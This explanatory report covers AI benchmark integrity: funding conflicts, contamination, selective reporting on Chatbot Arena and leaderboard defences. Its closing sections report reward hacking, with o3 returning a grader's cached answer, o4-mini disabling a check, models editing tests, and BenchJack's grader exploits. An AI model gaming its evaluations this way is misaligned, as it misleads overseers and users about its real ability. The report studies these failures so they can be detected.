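Experts' time is expensive, and the companies most willing to pay for a hard test are often the ones whose models will be tested. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this and did not have it when it released the benchmark in November 2024. OpenAI gave permission shortly before announcing in December that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models.

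The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* cites a post saying that the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath's problems had agreed to keep them confidential, and that most believed only Epoch AI would use them. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. One commenter on the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* called the arrangement an obvious conflict of interest, and another wanted OpenAI to state publicly how it had used the data.

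Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted to mistakes, saying "We should have pushed harder for the ability to be transparent". Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned and could see the questions and solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch AI would withhold. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch AI was still finalising the withheld set, so it could not have been used to check o3's score in December.

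In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%, less than half of what OpenAI had announced. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* notes that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version and that the set of problems had changed since. The gap is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems.

The withheld solutions later allowed a direct check of whether OpenAI's access gave it an advantage. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tiers 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. Only 53 solutions in Tiers 1–3 were withheld, so the 95% interval for the difference in those tiers extends about 15 points each way, and the check could detect only a large advantage.

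The 2026 audit provides some further evidence that GPT-5.5 had not memorised the solutions. GPT-5.5's score went up when Epoch AI corrected errors in the solutions, whereas a model that had memorised them would have reproduced the errors and lost marks. OpenAI could still have benefited in subtler ways, for example by training its models on similar kinds of problem.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they took part. It also changed the terms for a newer *FrontierMath* set of unsolved research problems. Anyone can buy the programs that check solutions, and Epoch AI rules out exclusive access. By July 2026, OpenAI was the only buyer, according to systems-analysis.ru, so access was still unequal.

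Developers also publish scores for their competitors, and can change them. Fortune found that OpenAI had edited several results on its announcement page for GPT-6 Astra and briefly changed the FrontierMath scores of its own GPT-5.6 Sol and an Anthropic model. OpenAI also raised Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, but later said it might restore the lower figure because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

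### Letting outsiders check a private test

FutureHouse was able to audit Humanity's Last Exam without anyone's permission, and published its findings about six months after the exam appeared. Epoch AI had offered rewards for reporting errors in FrontierMath since 2024, but outsiders could see only a few sample questions, and most of the errors remained for about a year and a half. Publishing all of FrontierMath's questions, however, would have let developers train on them.

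Some newer tests have no answer key. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) presents 68 public problems that were unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The weak point is the translation into Lean, because if the formal statement differs from the conjecture, the computer will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

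Proofs in ordinary language still need human judges. Expert graders for First Proof, a test based on unpublished results from mathematicians' own research, met at Harvard for two days in 2026. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that they passed proofs with minor, easily fixed flaws, as journals do, and that borderline answers left the final scores slightly uncertain.

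A test with a secret key can still publish samples. Epoch AI has released 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, with logs of models' attempts, so outsiders can see how the grading works. Twelve problems are too few to estimate the error rate. Even if they were chosen at random and had no errors, it would be plausible that one in five of the rest did. An outside auditor could get a better estimate by checking 100 random problems under a confidentiality agreement. If 10 of them had errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would be about 4% to 16%. The auditor would need the right to publish that result without the owner's or the sponsor's consent.

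Corrections also need version numbers. Epoch AI's public changelog lists how many problems it corrected and removed, and the old version's page is still available. GPT-5.5 scored 35% on the old version and 72.5% on the corrected one, so a chart that mixed the two would make the corrections look like progress in the models. To keep scores comparable, testers have to rerun older models after each correction. If a model has been withdrawn, they can only regrade its saved answers to questions whose wording did not change.

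## How do test questions reach the training data, and what does that do to scores?

Most older benchmarks, unlike FrontierMath, are public, and developers gather training data from the web that hosts them. When researchers have tested models on fresh questions, they have usually found that leaks raised scores by a few percentage points or not at all. Training on tasks that resemble the test can add 10 or 20 points, and the usual checks for leaks don't detect it.

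### From exact copies to practice tasks

Test questions reach the training data most directly when they are copied verbatim. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3. One of its training sets contained at least 49.5% of the test items in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team, which had reported ZebraLogic scores for the model, has since fixed the error.

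Paraphrases and translations of a test question give the model the same information in different words. Spiesberger and colleagues also count a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. By that standard, Olmo 3's data contained duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and of at least 76% of a set of problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. For example, one MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the data included a differently written function that does the same job. This can happen without anyone copying MBPP, because flattening a list is a routine exercise.

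A model can also learn an answer from material related to the question. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private genetics test based on published case reports. The questions never leaked, but a model may have been trained on the reports. Similarly, software projects publish release notes and discussions that explain how they fixed a bug.

Questions can also leak when testers send them to a hosted model, as ARC Prize does with its semi-private set. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had to send their secret problems to several companies. They believed that providers typically don't train on such data, but they kept a few problems back in case the others leaked.

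Finally, developers create practice tasks that resemble the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for agents that use a computer's command line. The team checked them for copies and close paraphrases of 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including three versions of Terminal-Bench. A task can pass that check and still train the same skills in the same format as Terminal-Bench. It is hard to call this cheating, since pupils work through practice papers before an exam and customers want agents that are good at such tasks. But after this training, a high score is weaker evidence of how the model will handle work it hasn't practised.

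### Searching for leaked questions

Developers usually check training data for test questions by searching for overlapping text. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 searched for 13-word sequences that appeared in both a training document and a test item, and its filter for GPT-4 searched for shared 50-character strings. A paraphrased question can pass both filters. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the duplicates they had found, no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them. Together, the filters removed 11% of the Codeforces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

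Searching training data by meaning finds more test questions than searching by wording. One team converted each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content had similar lists, and then had a language model judge the closest pairs. This took two days on eight GPUs for 260 gigabytes of text, which included only 1% of Olmo 3's pre-training data. Outsiders can't run this search for models whose training data is secret.

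Benchmark authors can also put a canary in their files, which is a random string that appears nowhere else, so that developers can delete any document that contains it. A model that can recite the canary has almost certainly trained on a marked file. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends strict filtering by canary and password protection for published test sets. However, people who discuss a question on a forum rarely copy the canary, so the filter misses their posts, and a model that can't recite it may still have seen the questions.

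Another way to detect a leak is to give a model part of a test item and ask it to complete the rest. An exact completion is strong evidence of a leak if the wording is hard to guess. Failure to complete the item is little evidence against a leak, because a model can benefit from having seen a question without being able to recite it. Angulo and colleagues conclude that it is often unknown whether test items leaked into a closed model, and they designed a reporting form that accepts "unknown" as an answer.

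One way to look for leaked test questions is to measure how much a model can guess from limited information. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, reports that models identified the faulty file from the bug report alone in up to 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, but in at most 53% of tasks from other software projects. The gap suggests that the models remember something from training, though perhaps only the famous projects and not the test items. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) describes a more detailed test that reveals a bug report piece by piece and grades whether the model recalls the affected file, the logic of the repair or the actual code.

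### Questions from after the training cutoff

A model cannot have trained on questions written after its training cutoff, the date of its latest training data, so testers look for leaks by comparing its scores on items from before and after that date. Several recent comparisons found no sign of leaks. *InteractBench* (2026) compared scores on programming-contest problems by year and found no sudden drop for any of six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) found no consistent fall on newer exams. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, 14 of 15 models did at least as well on items newer than their cutoff, although there were only three such items for GPT-5.4.

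Forecasting questions gave a very different result. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on events decided before their training cutoff. Removing questions about those events also changed the ranking of the models considerably. The rank correlation between the old order and the new was only 0.53 (1 would mean the same order). The models could learn the outcomes from news reports without seeing the questions, so a search for overlapping text would not have found this leak.

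Newer questions may also be harder or easier than older ones. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1's scores differed by just 1.6 points between earlier and later periods. But the periods differed in the number of papers and possibly in the difficulty of the topics, so the small difference doesn't rule out a large effect from contamination.

The training cutoff can be uncertain. According to *Beyond Passing Tests*, the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot don't state one in the sources that the review examined. Nemotron 3 Ultra has two cutoffs, September 2025 for its pre-training data and May 2026 for its later training data. Anthropic's current models have cutoffs as late as June 2026, which leaves only a few months of usable questions.

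### Writing a twin of the test

Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI built GSM1k, a new version of GSM8K, to check whether the original questions had leaked into training data. Some models were up to 8% less accurate on the new version. The team showed people three GSM8K problems at a time and asked them to write new ones of similar difficulty without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. After further checks, and a final cut to match the size of GSM8K's answers, 1,205 of the original 2,108 problems remained.

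The team also checked that GSM1k was similar to GSM8K in style and difficulty. People asked to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five were right 21.8% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 problems from GSM8K or 4.4 from GSM1k. Two models whose training data predated GSM8K scored about the same on both sets.

Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k, while leading models showed little or no drop. Their developers may have filtered the training data better, or these models may have been good enough at arithmetic that leaked answers made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family that showed no drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Memorisation accounted for only part of the weaker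 models' scores. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

Newer twin tests have found even less sign of inflated scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview covers CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts whose items were mostly in the training data. Anthropic wrote 100 altered versions, and all the models scored slightly higher on them than on the originals, according to the online summary *Benchmark Contamination*. In *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of Australian clinical policy, 28 models averaged 68.3% on the public items and 72.0% on the hidden ones. But the test has only 30 public items, so the 95% interval for one model extends about 16 points each way, and *AusClinBench* doesn't treat the comparison as a test for contamination.

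*NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, has two matched sets of questions, only one of which is public. The 13 models first tested ranked almost identically on both, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. *NitiBench+* treats a later model as having seen the public questions if it scores much higher on them than on the other set. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reporting the gap between the two scores separately for each model, with its margin of error, because an average over all models would hide the few that had memorised the test.

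### Practice without any leaked question

Twin tests can't detect training that improves a model's scores on both sets. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, studied a common form of it, which is practice on the kind of task in the test. They tested 56 models on MMLU and GSM8K and compared those trained before and after November 2023, when developers began to describe such practices in their reports. To allow for the fact that larger training runs produce better models, they fitted this equation:

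A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

Here A is a model's accuracy and C is the computation used in its pre-training. The constant c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above r, the level of random guessing, and α is the rate of the rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models after allowing for computation, and ε is noise. The newer models' advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

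The team then trained every model on the same extra data before testing it again. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved much more than the newer ones. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on both tests, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Two further experiments support the explanation. When the team gave the practice only to some copies of the older models, those copies gained a similar advantage over the originals, and the advantage disappeared once all had practised. The team also changed the format of two other tests, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge (a science test unrelated to ARC-AGI). Newer models had no advantage in the usual format, where a model's answer depends on the probability it assigns to each possible completion, but they led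 by 11 to 12 points when the same questions came with lettered options. If they had memorised the answers, they should have led in both formats, so they had mostly become better at multiple-choice tests.

This kind of practice can also change which models look best. Before the adjustment, Qwen 1.5 was clearly ahead of Llama 2, and the Pythia models did no better than chance on MMLU. Afterwards, none of the three families was better than the others for the same amount of computation.

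Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training models for the kind of task in a test to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and athletes everywhere took it up. Similarly, the researchers want testers to give every model the same task training before comparing scores. That works for research on open models, but outsiders usually can't retrain a closed model, and a buyer wants to know how the product performs as sold.

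Whether practice of this kind is a problem depends on how far the skill carries over. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test based on short stories. The model's accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to 86%, the same level as on the practised half, so a twin test would have found no gap. The model did not improve on a related test, True Detective, but it scored close to random guessing there, so the test might have missed a real gain. Practice on rewritten MBPP problems also raised the score on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55% to 67%, which looks like a more general improvement.

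The team also tried a realistic share of near-copies, with four of each practised item in 10,000 training examples. They based this share on the rate of duplicates for MBPP because Olmo 3's data contained none for MuSR. In all three models tested, accuracy on unpractised MuSR items was 10 to 11 points higher than after training without the near-copies. Rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one version lowered the score, so the effect may be much smaller on other tests.

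### SWE-bench Verified

The 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem gives the model a bug report or feature request and the code from before the fix, but not the tests that check its repair. OpenAI created the set in 2024 from an older benchmark, after three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 of its problems for vague descriptions and unfair tests.

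After a rapid early rise, the best score grew only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. In another 26, the tests checked for features beyond those described. For example, one description covered a single bug in the mathematics library SymPy, but the tests covered three bugs that the original programmers had fixed together.

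The faulty problems made up 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, an uncontaminated model could score at most about 84%.

Some models did have inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a new setting called "edit_only" in the web framework Django. The description didn't ask for it, but GPT-5.2 noted in its reasoning that Django might have added such a setting around version 4.1. (Gemini 3's reasoning on ARC puzzles has also shown signs of exposure to the benchmark.)

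OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about every task, with up to 15 rounds of questions for each. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the repaired line of code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. GPT-5.2 wrote the original fix after being given a hint that a login function should not search the database when the username is missing. Most of that fix follows from the hint, but it also checks for a missing password, which was not in the hint.

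These examples show that solutions leaked into the training of models from three companies. They don't show how many points the leaks added, because OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks that each model could recall. GPT-5 had access to the solutions while it asked its questions, although another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve a problem if they had seen it during training. It stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and urged other developers to do the same.

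Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, according to a comment on the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. It failed about 30 of the 500 problems, so it passed at least 50 of the 82 that OpenAI had judged faulty. It may have memorized what the hidden tests required, or guessed it as an experienced programmer might. Some of the 82 may also have been fairer than the reviewers thought.

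Anthropic had a Claude model estimate the probability that each repair was memorised. The method gives weight to copied code and distinctive comments, according to the online summary *SWE-bench*. Claude Mythos Preview stayed well ahead of other models however strictly Anthropic excluded suspicious repairs. This is good evidence for the ranking but weaker evidence for its 93.9% score, because a model that remembers only the name of a setting can write the rest of the repair itself without being flagged.

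OpenAI found fewer leaks in its recommended replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and no model could recite a complete solution. But OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in less than five months, on 8 July 2026, after auditing 731 tasks and finding about 30% of them faulty, as Hyrax's *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026) recounts. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Cleaner training data would not have prevented this, because those models found the answers during the test.

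### What the defences cost

A private test set keeps the questions out of training data. Angulo and colleagues argue that it does nothing about source documents, known outcomes, familiar patterns or answers that a model finds during the test. Private sets have not clearly delayed saturation either, and they make scores harder to compare, because only the owner can run the test and a developer's result on the public questions may not match the owner's on the private ones. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) recommends keeping the questions secret but publishing how the owner writes, checks and grades them. An owner can also set an end date for the secrecy, as Zhang and colleagues did when they promised to publish GSM1k by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%.

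Using only questions from after the training cutoff creates a different problem, because models have different cutoffs. If one model's data ends in January and another's in June, a fair comparison has to leave out questions from before June, and scores on the smaller set have a wider margin of error. New questions also offer no protection once they are online and the model can search the web. *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks* describes a 2025 experiment in which some models' scores fell by 15% when researchers blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosted some of the test data.

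Some benchmarks replace their questions regularly. LiveBench, which started in 2024, adds questions based on recent material such as news articles and mathematics contests. Scores from different editions aren't directly comparable, so testers have to run some of the same models on the old and new editions. If those models all lose about 6 points on the new edition, it is probably about 6 points harder for models of similar ability. A 6-point correction may not hold for much stronger models.

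Regular replacement may also become more expensive. Esposito and Zhang describe the value of an item for telling the best models apart as

d = φ(θ − c)(1 − z),

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models and z is its exposure, from 0 for a secret item to 1 for one that developers or models can fully predict. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches ability. An item therefore loses value when it leaks and also when models outgrow it, so each replacement has to be harder than the last. The authors assume that the cost climbs ever faster, because fewer and fewer experts can write such questions. This is less likely to hold for tasks that a program can generate.

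A program can easily generate variants of a question by putting new names and numbers into the same problem for every test. Zhang and colleagues point out that these variants cover only a tiny part of the possible problems, and a model can learn the pattern behind them. If each tester draws different variants, their scores also differ by chance, but a fixed set can leak like any other test questions. Equivalent variants are sometimes too hard to make. Anthropic left out its results on MMMU-Pro, a test with many images, because a large share of the images were in the training data and it could not estimate the effect.

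None of these four defences stops developers from training models on similar tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest reporting a second benchmark of the same ability alongside the main one. If a model improves on only one of them, the gain is probably narrow. The model must already score well above chance on the second benchmark, and the check works only while developers aren't training for that benchmark too.

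## How can a score rise without a more capable model?

A score can rise without any change to the model. A developer can test the model many times and publish only the best result, which usually adds a few points. A model can also get credit for tasks it hasn't done by exploiting the grader, and researchers have shown that this could produce perfect scores on several well-known agent benchmarks. The clearest measurement on a real model found that access to existing solutions added about 14 points to its score.

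### Choosing which results to publish

A developer may run a new model on dozens of benchmarks and announce only the favourable results. Each published score can be correct even though the selection overstates the model's ability. A developer can also select among repeated runs of a single benchmark. Given the spread that Bjarnason and colleagues found across ten identical runs, publishing only the best run would raise the reported score roughly 1 to 3 points above the average.

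Developers also choose the set-up. In *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, Reiter says that Alejandro Cuadron tested OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. Reiter accuses OpenAI of gaming the benchmark by changing the set-up, though he concedes that the change might be justified. The gap alone is weak evidence of gaming, because a different harness can change scores on this benchmark by up to 15 points. A developer would be reporting selectively if it tried several harnesses and disclosed only the best score.

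### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The organisation that runs it, LMArena (now called Arena), turns the votes into a rating for each model. Visitors bring new requests every day, so a developer can't memorise the test, but it can choose which model to enter.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They also collected a sample of contests from January to March 2025 to find out who owned the anonymous models. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested in the month before it released Llama 4. Google had 10 over the three months, and no academic laboratory had any. LMArena listed only models that the public could use, so a developer could test many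 variants, release the one with the best rating and never disclose the others.

Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, a company whose models compete on the site, and the paper acknowledges this. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised to state explicitly in a future version of the policy that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that the old version had not made this clear.

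### The best of 27 equal variants

Picking the best rating inflates it even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose that N variants have the same true strength, and that chance in the votes gives each measured rating an error with standard error σ. If the errors follow a normal curve, the probability that all N of them stay below t standard errors is Φ(t)^N, where Φ(t) is the probability for a single variant. With 27 variants, this reaches one half at t = 1.95. The average of the largest error is slightly higher:

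E[largest error] = σ ∫ t N φ(t) Φ(t)^(N−1) dt ≈ 2.0σ for N = 27,

where φ is the height of the normal curve. The best of 27 equally good variants will therefore be, on average, about 2.0 standard errors above its true level. The figure is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty, so the first few extra entries bring most of the gain.

The usual 95% error bar should miss a variant's true score once in 20 times, but it misses the true score of the luckiest of 27 variants about half the time. In those cases, the measured score is more than 1.96 standard errors too high.

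Cohere tested the effect on the site by entering two identical copies of its model Aya-Vision-8B. One was rated 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena pointed out that the confidence intervals, which extended about 21 points each way, overlapped. The 17-point gap is ordinary chance, but this doesn't answer the criticism, because picking the highest of several scores favors copies that got lucky. Intervals of that width imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

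LMArena calculated a smaller gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The same formula gives that result if the standard error is about 5 points, which is plausible because more votes make each rating more precise. Singh and colleagues' simulation is less informative. Their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of ratings, and the size of the gain depends directly on that spread.

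Real variants also differ in quality, and LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is a good thing. How much of the winner's lead is real depends on how much the variants differ. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of τ, the real share of the lead is on average

τ² / (τ² + σ²).

With τ and σ both at 11 points, the highest scorer among 27 variants would lead the average variant by about 31 points, but half of that lead would be luck.

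New votes don't share the lucky gain, because nobody used them to pick the winner. If the site combines 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, about 60% of the gain remains. If it uses only the new votes, the gain disappears at once, but the rating is less precise until more votes come in.

### Tuning to the voters' taste

A rating can also accurately reflect voters' preferences and still mislead people about a model's ability. In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Chatbot Arena, and users were puzzled because they did not find it that good. According to the press article *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta may have entered a version "optimized for conversationality" rather than the one users could get.

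LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, it said Meta should have made clearer that the model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". It also added the public version to the site and changed its rules. More votes would not have exposed this problem, because voters preferred the customised model's answers.

Access to the votes and requests may help developers with this kind of tuning. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The extra data helped little on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed requests and an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show how people would vote. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard and Chatbot Arena results have a correlation of 98.6%,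 but that figure comes from ordinary models and might not hold for a model trained specifically on Chatbot Arena data.

The two sides also disagreed about who received the data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. LMArena accused them of putting open models' share at 8.8%, when LMArena's own statistics showed 40.9%. Much of this dispute is about what counts as an open model. The paper's figure of about 9% covers only fully open-source models, and it lists another 29.7% for models whose weights alone are public. Together these make 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

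### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to publish every private result, limit private variants (to three at a time, for example), retire open and closed models at equal rates, choose models for contests more fairly, and list the models it retires. They had found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although only 47 were officially listed as retired.

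Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), which gives the site's rules as of 30 April 2026, includes a public list of retired models. If a developer tested a model anonymously before release, the site marks the model's rating as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. LMArena had originally promised this only for developers that tested more than 10 variants at once. Another rule addresses the problem with Maverick by requiring developers of models listed before public release to confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ.

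Developers may still test several variants on Arena and withdraw an unreleased one, and Arena still reports those results to them privately. Arena has reduced the effect of selection on the final rating, but readers can't correct a preliminary rating themselves because they can't see how many variants a developer tried.

### Limiting what entrants learn from the scores

Repeated testing is a bigger problem when the questions stay the same, because entrants can use each score to design the next entry. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, publishes the test questions but keeps the answers secret. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions. An entrant submits 100 sets of random guesses, flips every answer in the sets that score below 50%, and then takes a majority vote among the sets on each question. The combined entry will score about 60%, because each of the 100 scores gave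 the entrant a little information about the secret answers, but it would get only 50% on new questions.

Kaggle limits how often people can submit and how many digits of the score they see. It also ranks the final entries on a set of answers that it has not used for feedback. This protects the final ranking but not the public leaderboard during the competition.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a way to protect the public leaderboard as well. Their mechanism compares each new entry's score with the entrant's best published score. If the new score is better by more than a set margin η, the entrant sees the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise, the entrant sees the old best score again and learns only that the new entry did not beat it by more than η.

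The Ladder works because scores lie between 0 and 1, so an entrant can improve by more than η only about 1/η times. With a margin of 0.01, an entrant can make at most about 100 improvements, however many entries they submit, and therefore learns little about the secret answers. Blum and Hardt proved that, for k entries and n test questions, the Ladder's largest error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). With Kaggle's approach, the error can grow in proportion to √k. On a test with 10,000 questions, going from 100 to 10,000 entries could make Kaggle's error ten times larger, but would raise the Ladder's bound by only about 10%.

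The mechanism also has to be usable when nobody is attacking it. Blum and Hardt applied a version that needs no hand-picked margin to the entries from a real Kaggle competition, and the resulting leaderboard did not differ significantly from Kaggle's. The drawback is that entrants don't hear about small but real improvements.

The Ladder is vulnerable to an entrant who collects feedback through several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test questions needed to keep the error within a given limit rises roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. A company that tests private variants under separate names creates a similar problem, so a limit on feedback has to apply to the whole company. No leaderboard can limit feedback on a benchmark with published answers, because developers can score as many versions as they like on their own computers.

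### Models that exploit the grader

Reward hacking raises a score during the test itself, often without the developer intending it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, describes how OpenAI's o3 did this in tests of software engineering and AI research. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Its code found and returned the correct answer the grader had already computed, and stopped the grader from measuring the real running time.

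METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks it occurred in every run. METR suggests that o3 could see the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which made the program easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea of bypassing it. RE-Bench's tasks were also harder and used a different harness, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

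Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of this behaviour. METR asked o3 ten times whether one such plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Adding an instruction not to cheat, or to solve the task as intended, made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. When METR presented the task as help for scientists whose research had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. People who had attempted METR's tasks were paid more for higher scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way.

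NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its past test records and published the results in late 2025. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI, distinguish two types of cheating. In "solution contamination", the agent finds the answer during the test, for example on the web. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the scoring program without doing the intended task.

Successful cheating was rare in CAISI's records. It accounted for at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, where GPT-5 and o3 found published solutions online. On SWE-bench Verified, the two types of cheating together made up about 0.3% of runs. In one case, OpenAI's o4-mini was supposed to fix a bug that made an internal check fail, but it switched off the check instead. The rate was highest, at 4.8%, on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where an agent has to exploit a particular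 security flaw in a server. Several models instead overwhelmed the server with traffic, and the grader accepted this as a success.

Models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. CAISI found that all 14 models it examined on Cybench tried to guess at least one secret answer, though none succeeded. On SWE-bench Verified, five models edited the tests that would check their work, but this didn't affect their scores because the harness restores the original tests before grading.

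CAISI counts a run as cheating if it defeats the purpose of the measurement, whatever the model understood. CAISI's *Background* explains that the evaluator's intent matters for measurement, not the model's. This definition is useful for judging whether a score is valid. *OWE-Bench* requires evidence of the model's purpose, and this narrower definition is more useful for judging the model's behaviour. The two definitions can give very different cheating rates for the same runs.

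### What an attacker could do

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an automated agent could use such flaws to score highly without solving a single task. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the agent scored 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests the use of desktop software.

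A similar audit from Berkeley followed a month later in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its system, BenchJack, uses an AI coding agent to study how a benchmark grades its tasks, search for known kinds of flaw and build an attack. The attack must go through the benchmark's normal procedure and use only information and actions available to a model under test. BenchJack found 219 flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

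The most damaging flaws came from the basic design of the tests. In many benchmarks, the agent shares an environment with the grader and can change things the grader relies on. In others, the agent can access the reference answers, or the grader runs code the agent wrote. BenchJack also found scoring rules that accept a loosely matching phrase, and AI judges that can be swayed by text in an answer. Many of the 219 flaws affected only one task, but a single flaw in the shared design could make a whole benchmark exploitable.

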